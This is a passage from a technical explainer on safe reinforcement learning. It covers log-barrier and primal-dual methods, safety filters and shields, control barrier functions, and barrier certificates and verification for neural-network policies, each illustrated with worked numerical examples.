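Smoothness is more worrying because the safety proof relies on it. The slope of a ReLU unit jumps at zero, so the assumption as stated rules out ReLU networks. Usmanova and colleagues argue that smoothness constants can be estimated for networks with smooth units, but warn that the estimates may be too high. Overestimates only slow learning, but underestimates permit unsafe steps. In Ni and Kamgarpour's formula, M is the sum of two constants of the policy network divided by (1 − γ)². Even if both constants were 1, M would be 20,000 at γ = 0.99 and the step size could be at most 0.00005. Once the gap has shrunk to η,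 this limit is at least 11 times smaller.

The way back keeps the policies from drifting too close to the limit by keeping the gap above a fixed multiple of η. Ni and Kamgarpour show that without it, the gap can shrink to the order of e^(−1/η), about 0.00005 for η = 0.1, and the agent would need extremely accurate estimates to take another safe step. In the analysis by Usmanova and colleagues, however, the multiple of η shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. If the cost always falls at a tenth of its maximum rate of change, the multiple is 1/240 for one constraint and about 2 in 100 million for three.

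### How many episodes does each step take?

Estimates need the most samples near the limit, where the agent divides by a small gap. In the one-number problem, the gap at the optimum is 0.1, and mismeasuring it by 0.01 changes the gradient by about 0.1. To reduce the gradient error to η, the agent must therefore measure the gap to within about η². Since halving an error takes four times as many samples, the samples needed per step grow as 1/η⁴. Halving η takes 16 times as many samples per step and, in Ni and Kamgarpour's theorem, about 64 times as many in total.

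Their error bound also gives an idea of the numbers for the wheeled robot. With n episodes per update, the estimate of the discounted cost is within

√(2/n) / (1 − γ) × √ln(2/δ)

of its average, with probability 1 − δ. The robot collects 30 episodes per update, and for 95 per cent confidence over all 330 policies, δ is about 0.015 per cent. With γ = 0.99, the margin of error is then about 80, while the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100. An agent with such a wide margin could hardly ever certify a step.

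To reduce the margin to 1, the robot would need about 190,000 episodes for a single update, while its whole training run has only about 10,000. The number is so high partly because the formula allows for the worst possible variation between episodes. But if the costs had a standard deviation of 30, as in the earlier example, an ordinary confidence interval would still require more than 10,000 episodes per update.

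Usmanova and colleagues tested LB-SGD on small problems with two to four variables, using only one to three measurements per step, with very little noise. They replaced very small or negative measured gaps with a small positive number to keep the gradient from becoming too large. LB-SGD still performed well. On a problem with four variables and linear constraints, it needed fewer measurements than two methods based on Gaussian processes and ran in 0.8 seconds, compared with 41 and 213 seconds. This supports their claim that the method scales better to many variables, but the tests didn't follow the sampling rule in the proof.

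Ni and Kamgarpour compared their algorithm, LB-SGD, with IPO, an earlier log-barrier method with a fixed step size, on a gridworld. They report that LB-SGD stayed safe and converged to the best policy, while IPO needed its step size tuned by hand to stay safe. As the theory predicts, LB-SGD needed more samples near the limit. They don't know whether safe exploration inherently requires these extra samples or whether the requirement comes only from their algorithm and its analysis.

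### Lowering the fine slowly

The barrier amplifies noise because its gradient divides by the gap. The gradient in a primal-dual method doesn't divide by the gap, but ordinary primal-dual methods violate the constraint when their weight on the cost is too low. In *Safe Primal-Dual Optimization with a Single Smooth Constraint*, Usmanova and Levy (2025) found a way to keep the weight high enough throughout. They believe theirs is the first primal-dual method that guarantees safe updates.

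They start with a large weight and lower it gradually, as Achiam and colleagues did in one of their tests, but they tie each reduction to the remaining gap so that the weight cannot fall too low. If the problem is convex and has a single constraint, every weight above one critical value leads to a feasible solution.

Suppose the task is to minimise (θ − 2)² subject to θ ≤ 1. With weight ν on the constraint, the best solution is θ = 2 − ν/2, so the critical weight is 2. If ν starts at 4, θ is 0 and the gap to the limit is 1. Usmanova and Levy's rule lowers the weight by a quarter of the gap, to 3.75, which raises θ to 0.125. The gap shrinks by an eighth each round, so it is about 0.26 after ten rounds and never reaches zero. While the algorithm looks for each new solution, it stays within a small ball around the previous one, where the known maximum slope of the constraint ensures safety.

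For problems like this one, which are strongly convex (curved like a bowl in every direction), the method needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, compared with 1/ε⁵ for LB-SGD. Training a neural network is a non-convex problem. For such problems, Usmanova and Levy solve a series of subproblems, each made convex by a term that penalises distance from the last solution. All the points they try are still feasible with high probability, but the number of samples rises to the order of 1/ε⁶, only a factor of 1/ε better than LB-SGD. With several constraints, the method needs another factor of 1/ε more samples, which cancels this advantage. It also has three nested loops, so a robot would have to retrain its policy almost to convergence each time it lowered the weight.

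The theorem covers general smooth functions, but nobody has yet shown how well the method trains a deep network. If γ = 0.99 and the policy network's constant is at least 1, Ni and Kamgarpour's constants give a maximum slope of at least 10,000 for the expected cost. A robot 10 below its cost budget could then search only within 0.001 of its current parameters before measuring its cost again.

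## Can a filter on actions guarantee safety?

A safety filter, or shield, tests each action, whereas the methods described so far test each policy before it acts. The network proposes an action, and the filter lets it through only if the agent can stay safe afterwards. Otherwise the filter substitutes an action that passes the test. The network can learn with any ordinary algorithm, and its mistakes do no harm as long as the filter works.

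The hard part is building the filter, because this has to be done before training starts and requires knowing how the environment responds to actions. Filters also usually keep the agent out of unsafe states altogether, whereas CPO and the Lyapunov method keep an average within a limit.

### Why checking the next state is not enough

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b) = 20²/10 = 40 metres. If the wall is 30 metres away, the car will hit it whatever the driver does, even though it will still be on open road half a second later. A filter that checked only the next state would let the car keep its speed until no action could prevent the crash. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the similar example of a car heading for a cliff, which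 has to slow down long before anything looks abnormal.

The filter therefore needs an invariant safe set, which is a set of safe states where the agent always has at least one action that is certain to keep it in the set. For the car, the set contains every state in which the wall is at least one stopping distance away. The filter accepts an action only if it keeps the agent in the set.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, is 50 metres from the wall, and makes a decision every half second. The filter lets it hold its speed, because at the next decision it will be 40 metres away and just able to stop. The filter blocks an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, which would leave the car 39.75 metres away with a stopping distance of 44.1 metres. Once the car is 40 metres away, the filter accepts only full braking.

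The safety proof is a short induction. If the car starts in the set and every action keeps it there, it never leaves. The proof doesn't depend on the network's size, its training or the quality of its proposals. If the model is correct, the filter therefore guarantees statewise safety with certainty for every policy during training, which is the strongest guarantee in the earlier table.

Combining two invariant safe sets gives another one, so there is a largest such set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds its theory on this set. The extended version proves that no fixed policy is certain to stay safe from a state outside it. If a policy were certain to stay safe from some state, it would also be certain to stay safe from every state it could reach from there. Together, these states would form an invariant safe set, so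 they would all belong to the largest one.

### Five ways to build a filter

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the safe set from a finite model by solving a game. At each turn, the environment does anything the model allows, and the agent responds with an action. The safe set is the agent's winning region, which contains the states from which it can avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the agent in this region.

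One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Up to 1 litre per second can flow out, whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Opening the valve could add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Closing it could lose 3 litres before it can reopen, so an open valve must stay open while the level is below 4 litres. The shield needs only the flow rates and these rules. The agent has to learn how the water level affects the heater's energy use.

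The shield provably interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation, whatever the agent did next. But the game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent, so the safety guarantee would no longer hold if 3 litres per second flowed into the tank, which is outside the model.

Shields were also tested with deep networks. In a simulation where a network steered a car around a block, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about when a submarine may surface, without changing the agent's score. The agent received only the screen image, but the shield read inputs such as the oxygen level directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need reliable sensors to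 supply those inputs.

In 2018, Gal Dalal and colleagues proposed a filter that learns its model from data. Their safety layer assumes that a safety signal c, such as closeness to an obstacle, changes linearly with the action:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a,

where a neural network predicts the sensitivities g(s). If the predicted signal is over its limit, the layer moves the action by the smallest amount that brings it back. Suppose c is 0.8, the limit is 1, g is (0.3, 0.4) and the network proposes the action (1, 1). The predicted signal is 1.5, so the layer changes the action to (0.4, 0.2), for which the prediction is exactly 1. With one active constraint, this takes a single formula.

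However, the prediction may be wrong, and it covers only one step. Braking fully for half a second instead of coasting changes the car's position by only 0.6 metres, so a layer that checked only the distance to the wall would react too late. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) classifies this method as having probabilistic rather than hard guarantees.

A control barrier function h measures how much room the agent has left. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge, the opposite of a barrier function that is high in unsafe states. For the car, h can be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

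rate of change of h ≥ −k · h.

If k is 0.5 per second and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, it may hold its speed at 80 metres from the wall, where h is 40. At 60 metres, h is 20 and the car must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more. At 40 metres, it must brake fully. The car therefore slows gradually, whereas the simpler check allowed full speed until the last moment.

Because the action affects the motion linearly here, finding the closest permitted action is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. Krasowski and colleagues describe how Cheng and colleagues (2019) reduced the computation further by training a second network to predict the filter's correction. The agent adds this prediction to its action, so the action is often already safe when it reaches the filter. The filter still checks the action, so errors in the second network do not affect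 the guarantee. The agent learned faster with this method than with unfiltered reinforcement learning on a pendulum task and a car-following task.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive safety filter (2021) searches for an escape plan at every step. The plan's first action must be as close as possible to the proposed one, and the plan must pass only through safe states and end in a small set where a known controller can keep the agent indefinitely. For the car, this set could consist of the states where it is stopped in front of the wall. The filter carries out the plan's first step, and if it finds no new plan at the next step, it continues with the old one, so the car always has a way to stop. A short planning horizon makes the filter too cautious. With plans of only six half-second steps, the car could never exceed 15 metres per second, even on an empty road.

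Reachability analysis calculates the safe set from the equations of motion. Hamilton–Jacobi methods work backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which the worst disturbance could force a failure. The remaining states form the largest invariant safe set. These methods usually divide the state space into a grid. With 100 points per variable, four variables give 100 million cells and six give a trillion. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four variables, and Oh and colleagues at six. Set-based methods work forwards, calculating a region that is certain to contain every state the agent could reach, and accept an action if the whole region is safe. Their computing time usually grows only polynomially with the number of variables, but they can represent only certain shapes of set.

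The designs differ in how much someone has to know beforehand.

| Filter | What someone must supply | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Shield from a finite model | A cautious finite model and formal safety rules | The calculation is feasible only for small models |
| Learned linear safety layer | Recorded data and a measurable safety signal | Prediction errors, and a horizon of one step |
| Control barrier function | The equations of motion, a bound on disturbances, and h itself | Finding a valid h is hard, especially with moving obstacles |
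| Predictive safety filter | A model, a bound on its error, and a safe place to end each plan | An optimisation problem at every step |
| Reachability analysis | The equations of motion and a bound on disturbances | Few variables, or restricted shapes of set |

### What happens to a rejected action

Krasowski and colleagues sorted 47 works with hard guarantees by how they deal with unsafe actions. Masking removes the unsafe actions before the network chooses. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which is either random or a fail-safe such as full braking. Projection uses the safe action closest to the one the network proposed.

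The choice of replacement action affects the data the agent learns from. Suppose the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and an untrained network proposes accelerations spread evenly between −5 and +5 m/s². Three quarters of its proposals are unsafe. Replacing them with random safe actions spreads the car's actions evenly between −5 and −2.5. With a fail-safe replacement, the car brakes fully at least three quarters of the time. With projection, it brakes at exactly 2.5 three quarters of the time, so most of its data come from the weakest braking that is still safe.

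The researchers compared the three approaches on an inverted pendulum and on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten runs each, and all the filters used the same invariant safe set. No filtered agent violated the constraint, while the unfiltered agents still violated it after converging.

On the drone, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than projection or masking, and intervened less often. Projection sometimes failed because small numerical errors left its optimisation problem without a solution. It also tends to leave the agent near the edge of the safe set, where few safe next actions remain. Masking was easy to implement for discrete actions, but the version for continuous actions required the safe actions to form a box. The researchers recommend projection only if a barrier function or predictive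 controller already exists. The pendulum has only two state variables and the drone six, so the ranking may not hold for more complex robots.

After an intervention, the algorithm can record the proposed action, the executed one, or both for training, and it can add a penalty for an unsafe proposal. Recording the proposal with a penalty worked best for both replacement and projection. Recording the executed action helped projection but hurt replacement, particularly with PPO, which assumes that its data come from the current policy. That policy may hardly ever have chosen the replacement action.

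### Does the agent become dependent on its filter?

If an agent never experiences the consequences of unsafe actions, it may never learn to avoid them. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to reward an agent when the shield replaces its unsafe action. If the agent receives the reward of the replacement action, an unsafe proposal earns as much as the safe action that replaces it, and the final policy may well still propose unsafe actions. If the agent receives a penalty, it has a reason to avoid unsafe proposals but isn't guaranteed to do so. They conclude that in both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

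A penalty for proposing unsafe actions does not have to lower the best achievable reward, because an agent can achieve any behaviour the filter permits by proposing the safe actions itself, which incurs no penalty. The best policy would therefore stay safe without the filter. However, a trained network is at best close to this policy, and without the filter, one unsafe proposal may be enough to cause an accident.

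*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) describes SAILR, a method whose guarantee also covers the learned policy when it runs without the filter. SAILR compares each proposed action with what a backup policy would do, and intervenes if the action's estimated cost advantage over the backup is above a threshold η. An ordinary algorithm then learns in a modified environment that takes the interventions into account.

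This threshold also limits the total cost, by the identity behind CPO. If every action the wheeled robot carries out has a cost advantage of at most η, the expected cost of a 1,000-step episode is at most 1,000η higher than the backup's. With a backup cost of 15 and a budget of 25, η can be 0.01, the same allowance per step as in the Lyapunov method. Unlike the other filters, this one limits expected cost, so it can allow some risk as long as the total stays small.

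Small errors in the estimates add up over the episode, as with the Lyapunov method. SAILR's guarantee requires an intervention rule from the class defined in the paper as admissible. The guarantee for the policy without the filter also requires the learning algorithm to find a nearly optimal solution in the modified environment. That is hard to verify for a neural network, so switching off the filter remains riskier than keeping it.

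### Does filtering cost reward?

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not limit what the agent can achieve, although many researchers have assumed that it does. Their perfect filter replaces every action that could take the agent out of the largest invariant safe set and leaves all other actions unchanged. Earlier work found that a policy unaware of its filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, so that the robot jerks back and forth as the filter overrides them.

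The argument compares two problems. In the first, the agent may choose only safe actions. In the second, it may propose anything, but the filter φ turns its proposal a into the executed action φ(s, a). The best value of a state in the second problem satisfies

V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ × the average of V(s′)].

Every executed action is safe, and the agent can execute any safe action by proposing it. The maximum over all proposals therefore equals the maximum over safe actions, so the filtered problem and the problem restricted to safe actions have the same Bellman optimality equation. When γ is below 1, this equation has only one solution, so the best achievable return is the same in both problems. A policy within ε of the best return in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best safe policy's return, as long as the filter stays on.

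The theorem has three parts. All training stays inside the safe set, any algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one, and an optimal policy in the filtered environment is as good as the best safe policy. It assumes that training starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. The second part also requires that the algorithm's usual conditions, such as trying enough different actions, still hold with the filter in place. Oh and colleagues cite convergence proofs for Q-learning with a table and for some actor-critic methods, but such proofs generally do not cover the deep networks engineers use. The theorem also does not cover how long learning takes.

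The strongest assumption is that a perfect filter exists and someone has built it. If every action carries a one-in-a-billion chance of a skid into the wall, no state is perfectly safe and the largest invariant safe set is empty. If the filter is too cautious, the agent can lose reward permanently. In the earlier tunnel example, a filter without information about whether there was a pit would have to block the tunnel even if it were harmless. The theorem is consistent with this example because a perfect filter has that information.

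For their experiments, Oh and colleagues used a simulated car with continuous controls in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In Goal, the car had to reach a target while avoiding pillars and a surrounding wall, and in Circle it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. Exact reachability was impossible with 72 and 40 sensor readings, so they trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates how safe a state is. They built two filters from these:

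- The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car reaches a safe stop.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in five runs on either task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than CPO or SAC. SAC is an ordinary algorithm, which the researchers trained without a filter, ending each episode at the first violation. Both filters used learned networks, but the rollout-based filter simulates the outcome before relying on the fallback policy, so a poor fallback makes it more conservative but not unsafe.

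Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the final return of the unfiltered one. In Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned faster and reached a clearly higher return. This advantage does not follow from the theorem, since a filter cannot raise the best achievable return. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter saved time by ruling out attempts that would have ended at the wall. CPO learned more slowly, but in Goal it eventually reached the same return as the others. The comparison of violations is somewhat unfair to CPO, which limits only the average cost.

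The figure of zero violations covers only the period when the agent was learning the task. Before that, the researchers trained the fallback policy for 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 steps of task training for Goal and 150,000 for Circle. They also tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept those with the highest return and fewest violations. This training and tuning is harmless in a simulator but would not be on a real road. The experiment also did not test what happens when the filter's predictions differ from reality, because both the predictions and the driving took place in simulation.

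### Learning through a filter

An algorithm can also learn poorly because the filter hides the effect of the network's choices. Suppose the car must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more, and the filter uses projection. Whether the network proposes holding speed or braking gently at 1, the car brakes at 2.5. A small change in the proposal does not change the executed action, so the gradient of the action with respect to the proposal is zero and gives no indication of how to adjust the proposal. With two-dimensional actions, a change along the edge of the safe range still affects the executed action, but a change directly towards or away from the edge does not.

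*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes two places to put the projection. It can be part of the environment, in which case the algorithm learns a possibly unsafe policy and treats the projection as a black box. Or it can be part of the policy, which is then safe by construction, and the algorithm can calculate gradients through the projection. This choice affects learning, but it need not affect safety, because the executed actions may be identical either way.

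According to 2020 work by Gros and colleagues, cited by Krasowski and colleagues, Q-learning can stay as it is if it learns from the proposed actions, but policy-gradient methods should include the projection in the gradient for stable learning. A simpler remedy is a penalty proportional to the distance between the proposed and executed actions, which pushes the network towards the safe range even where changing the proposed action doesn't change the executed one. Krasowski and colleagues found it unclear whether the exact correction is necessary in practice or a penalty is enough.

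*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the value estimates as well as the actions. Its method, RLPD-GX, learns from both recorded and new data. A component called the Guardian projects each new action onto a set of safe actions, and the algorithm considers only safe actions when it estimates the value of the next state. Otherwise the estimate could include a high reward for an action that the Guardian would never allow. Cai and colleagues prove that these restricted value updates converge if they are computed exactly. The mathematics is similar to Oh and colleagues' argument, but the proof takes the set of safe actions as given.

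On 26 Atari games, RLPD-GX averaged 3.02, where a human player scores 1, compared with 2.69 for the best alternative. In a separate test on six games, removing the Guardian lowered every score, with drops of 18 per cent in Crazy Climber and 40 per cent in Amidar. Keeping the projection but removing the restricted value estimates also lowered every score. In Qbert and Breakout, this version scored slightly lower than the one without any Guardian, which suggests that a filter on actions can hurt learning if the value estimates are not also restricted.

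The safety results are less convincing. On Seaquest, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, more than twice that of the best alternative. But an agent with a correct filter and an invariant safe set would never violate the constraints. Cai and colleagues define safety by a rule that allows or forbids each action in each state, and they do not require an allowed action to lead to a state that has another allowed action. Such a rule could let the braking car travel at full speed until every action was forbidden. Joystick commands also have no obvious distance between them, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that projection may be impossible to define for discrete actions.

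### When the filter's model is wrong

Suppose the filter is built for a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared, but worn brakes manage only 4. If the car is heading for the wall at 20 metres per second, the filter waits until it is 40 metres away to apply full braking. The car then hits the wall at about 9 metres per second, even though the filter worked as designed. Training the driving network better would not have helped, because the filter would still have let the car get that close at that speed.

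The designer can allow for worn brakes by assuming from the start that the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, but this lowers its top speed with a clear view of 50 metres from 22.4 to 20 metres per second. If the filter must also allow for ice, on which the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, the top speed falls to 14 metres per second. In general, the model must include every disturbance that could occur. Krasowski and colleagues note that Wabersich and Zeilinger approximate the dynamics with a Gaussian process, so they can give a hard guarantee only if they instead assume known dynamics with bounded disturbances.

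The filter also needs an estimate of the current state with a known error bound, so the guarantee for a self-driving car holds only if its perception errors stay within that bound. Someone can drive into a car even when it is standing still, so engineers often prove a weaker property, such as that the car is never at fault in a collision.

Some filters check their model while the agent acts. Fulton and Platzer combined a filter with a monitor that compares each observed change of state with the model's prediction. In their 2019 version, the designer supplies several models, and the agent is provably safe if at least one of them is correct at all times.

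## Can safety be proved for the neural network itself?

A safety filter's proof covers the filter but not the network. To show that the network itself is safe, a verifier has to analyse the closed loop, in which the network picks an action, the action changes the state, and the network picks its next action based on the new state.

One method extends the set-based reachability analysis from the previous section to the whole loop. The verifier takes the set of possible starting states, works out which actions the network could choose there and where they would lead, and repeats this from the new set. If none of the sets over 200 rounds contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for 200 steps. The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so verifiers enclose them in simple shapes such as boxes. A "safe" verdict is still a proof, but an "unsafe" one may only mean that the boxes were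 too loose.

If random disturbances can push the system almost anywhere, the reachable sets soon include unsafe states, even if the system is unlikely to reach them. The verifier then has to bound the probability of reaching one, rather than prove that it never happens.

### Kushner's bound

A barrier function B assigns every state a number that is never negative. Unlike a control barrier function, it doesn't select actions, and unlike a logarithmic barrier, it depends on the state and not on the policy's total cost. It must meet three conditions:

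- In the starting state, B is at most η.
- In every unsafe state, B is at least ν, which is larger than η.
- Under the policy, the expected value of B rises by at most c per step, from any state.

Harold Kushner's theorem of 1967 then limits the chance of reaching an unsafe state within T steps:

P(unsafe within T steps) ≤ (η + cT) / ν.

To see why, suppose the system freezes as soon as it enters an unsafe state. After T steps, the expected value of B is at most η + cT. It is also at least pν, where p is the probability that the system has frozen by then, because B is at least ν in unsafe states and never negative elsewhere. So pν cannot exceed η + cT.

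With η = 0.1, c = 0.001, T = 100 and ν = 1, the bound is 0.1 + 0.1 = 20 per cent. It rises to 60 per cent for 500 steps and 100 per cent for 900, so it would be useless for the wheeled robot's 1,000-step episodes. Keeping the risk below 5 per cent over 1,000 steps with η = 0.01 would require a c of at most 0.00004. If c is zero, B is a supermartingale, meaning its expected value never rises, and the bound doesn't depend on T.

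Suppose a robot starts 10 steps from a pit, and each move takes it one step closer with probability 0.4 or one step further away with probability 0.6. Let B be (2/3) to the power of the robot's distance from the pit, which equals 1 in the pit. A step towards the pit multiplies B by 1.5, and a step away multiplies it by 2/3. The average factor is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1, so c is zero. The chance of ever reaching the pit is therefore at most (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 per cent.

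This certificate holds for only one policy. If an update makes both moves equally likely, B grows by about 8 per cent per step on average. B then gives a bound above 100 per cent after 18 steps. Under this policy, the robot is certain to reach the pit eventually. A robot that runs 330 policies during training would need a valid certificate for each one before using it.

### Learning a barrier from data

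The third condition depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the expected change of B from the agent's own data. Their algorithm, KBSE, trains a deep network in the usual way and recalculates the barrier every 10,000 steps on most tasks:

1. It labels recorded states as safe or unsafe and fits B to the labels. B is a weighted sum of smooth bumps centred on 500 or 2,000 of these states.
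2. It sets η to the value of B at the start and ν to the lowest value of B in any unsafe state. If ν is not larger than η, it fits B again.
3. It estimates how much B would change after each action, adds a margin for error, and calculates c.

For the third step, KBSE takes a weighted average of B over recorded next states. The weights come from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are, so transitions that began with a similar state and action get the most weight. If three such transitions led to B values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected next value is 0.27. From a state where B is 0.25, the expected rise is 0.02. Majumdar and colleagues describe the search for a barrier as a linear program, but the published algorithm uses a regression for B and a min-max problem for c.

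The margin for error is ε times B̄, an upper limit on the size of B. With N samples and confidence 1 − ζ, the theorem gives

ε ≤ (1 + √(2 ln(1/ζ))) / √N.

As the number of samples grows without limit, ε falls to zero and the estimate converges to the true expected change, provided the environment belongs to the class of functions the kernel can represent. But the margin is large with the data used in the experiments, where 2,000 samples for most barriers and ζ = 0.00001 make ε about 0.13. In a state where B is at its minimum, the expected change can't be much below zero, so c must be roughly 0.13 B̄ or more. Since ν cannot exceed B̄, Kushner's bound over 1,000 steps would be around 130, and a probability bound above 1 is useless. Reducing the margin's contribution to the bound to 5 percentage points would take about 13 billion samples.

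KBSE nevertheless reports certified safety probabilities of 57 to 97 per cent, possibly because of its formula for c. The third condition must hold in every state, so c has to cover the worst state, but the printed formula takes the minimum over states. In addition, the supporting theorem requires only that a suitable action exists in each state, while Kushner's bound requires the policy to choose that action. The reported probabilities have therefore not been shown to be lower bounds on the network's safety.

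The barrier also does not keep the agent safe during training. In the published algorithm, KBSE intervenes only once the agent is in an unsafe state. It then fits a simple linear model to recent transitions and looks for the closest action that should bring B back down to ν or below. Violations ranged from 24 in 200,000 steps for an inverted pendulum to 105,113 in 600,000 steps for a four-legged robot. Majumdar and colleagues say that their formulation deliberately allows some violations and that the intermediate policies should gradually come to satisfy the constraints.

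KBSE's final policies did well on the harder tasks. Its four-legged robot earned an average reward of 5,820 with zero cost, while the best of four primal-dual methods earned 1,404 with a cost of 50. But on a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, KBSE had the highest cost of the five methods. These results support KBSE as a learning method but don't show that its certificates are correct.

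### Training a certificate along with the network

If the designer knows the dynamics, including the distribution of the noise, the certificate can be a neural network too. In 2023, Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić described a learner-verifier framework for this, cited in both *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) and *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026). The learner trains a policy and a candidate certificate V on sampled states. The verifier then checks the certificate's conditions over the whole state space. If it finds states where V might rise, it adds them to the training data, and the learner trains again.

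According to the central theorem in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023), V(s) is an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching the bad set from state s if the function V is non-negative everywhere, is at least 1 in the bad set, and never rises in expectation outside that set. A neural network V can follow the true probability more closely than a linear one, so it can give a tighter bound.

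Sampling alone cannot prove the condition, because V could rise between the samples. A verifier can check a grid of points and use a smoothness bound to cover the states between them, much as the robot certified nearby cells from one reading. Suppose V is expected to fall by 0.01 at every grid point, and this expected fall can change by at most 10 per unit of distance. Every state must then be within 0.001 of a grid point. If each variable runs from 0 to 1, the grid needs 500 points for one variable, 250,000 for two and more than 60 billion for four.

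Larger networks also need finer grids, because the usual smoothness bound is the product of the layers' bounds. If each layer can triple the difference between two inputs, two extra layers make the bound nine times larger. With four variables, the verifier then needs about 6,600 (9⁴) times as many grid points.

*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) describes interval-bound propagation, another way to check a certificate. The verifier passes a range of inputs through the network, one layer at a time, and calculates a range that contains every possible output. This is fast, but the ranges become too wide because the method ignores how values depend on each other. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, the calculated range for x − x is −1 to 1, even though x − x is always 0.

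In all these methods, the guarantee applies to a finished policy. The learner may produce many unsafe policies first, but these do no harm if it tries them only in the model.

### The cost of verifying a network

Each hidden unit in a ReLU network is either active, passing its input on, or inactive. A network with 96 hidden units, the same number as in the network Achiam and colleagues used, could have up to 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, combinations of active and inactive units. Verifiers can rule out most of these without checking them one by one, but the problem grows quickly with the size of the network. In a closed loop, it also grows with time, because the network acts again at each step and any looseness in the set computed at one step carries over into the next.

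Anderson, Verma and colleagues reported in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) that the best verifiers of the time could not verify any of their benchmark networks within half an hour. This result is weak evidence about current verifiers, but a safe training run would need such a proof before every update.

Even policies that are much easier to analyse than neural networks can take a lot of computation to verify. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees, which divide the state space into boxes and assign one action to each. A tree with 10 boxes can split a reachable set into up to 10 pieces at each step, so five steps could produce 100,000 pieces. The verifier discards duplicates and pieces that lie inside others, but it still sometimes runs out of memory on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole and the state has only four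 variables. For the task with the car in the valley, the researchers divided the starting positions into 16,384 regions and verified each separately.

KBSE's computing time depends less directly on the number of state variables, because it compares a fixed number of samples instead of dividing the state space. Training took about 3.3 hours for a one-legged robot with 11 state variables and 8.5 hours for a humanoid with 376. Comparable methods without a barrier took about 2.6 to 2.9 hours for the one-legged robot and 4.4 to 5 hours for the humanoid. KBSE's times include estimating a barrier from samples, but not proving that it is valid everywhere.

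### Verifying a simpler controller during training

Anderson and colleagues avoided the problem by verifying a simpler controller and using it to supervise the network. Their system, REVEL, has a shield that consists of linear controllers, each responsible for one region of the state space. A verifier finds an invariant safe set for the shield, and the shield replaces any network action that could take the system out of this set.

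Unlike the filters in the previous section, REVEL's shield learns to imitate the network more closely after each round of training. REVEL verifies each new shield before using it, by proving a whole range of controllers safe at once. For example, once REVEL has proved that every steering gain between 0.9 and 1.1 is safe, the next update can use any value in this range without a new proof.

Every policy during training is guaranteed to be safe, as long as the worst-case model covers everything the environment can do. The designer has to build this model by hand and supply a first shield that a verifier can prove safe. In tests on ten control tasks, REVEL outperformed a fixed shield on four, while CPO violated the constraints on eight. But on eight of the tasks, updating the shield took an average of 87 per cent of REVEL's computing time. On one of them, it took about seven hours, compared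 with 16 minutes for training the network.

*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) introduces SPICE, which learns the model instead. At each step, SPICE approximates the model by a linear one around the current state and works backwards from the safety rule to find which actions are acceptable. Suppose a car is moving at a speed of 0.9 and its limit is 1. Each step adds a tenth of its acceleration to its speed, with an error of up to 0.01. To stay within the limit for two steps, the car must keep its first acceleration to at most 0.9 and the sum of its two accelerations to at most 0.8. It may therefore accelerate by 0.9 now only if it can brake by 0.1 at the next step.

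SPICE looks only a few steps ahead, because its linear model is accurate only near the current state. On average, it had 89 per cent fewer violations than CPO, but the results varied widely. In one obstacle task it had 2 violations to CPO's 708, and in another it had 1,861 to CPO's 5,592.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, by Wang and Zhu, presents VELM, a method that checks safety over the whole episode. VELM models the environment with short formulas fitted to the data, because formulas are easier to verify than a neural model. It then trains a time-varying linear controller to imitate the network. A verifier calculates all the states this controller can reach in the learned model. If they are all safe, the network may explore within these states, and the linear controller takes over whenever the network could leave them.

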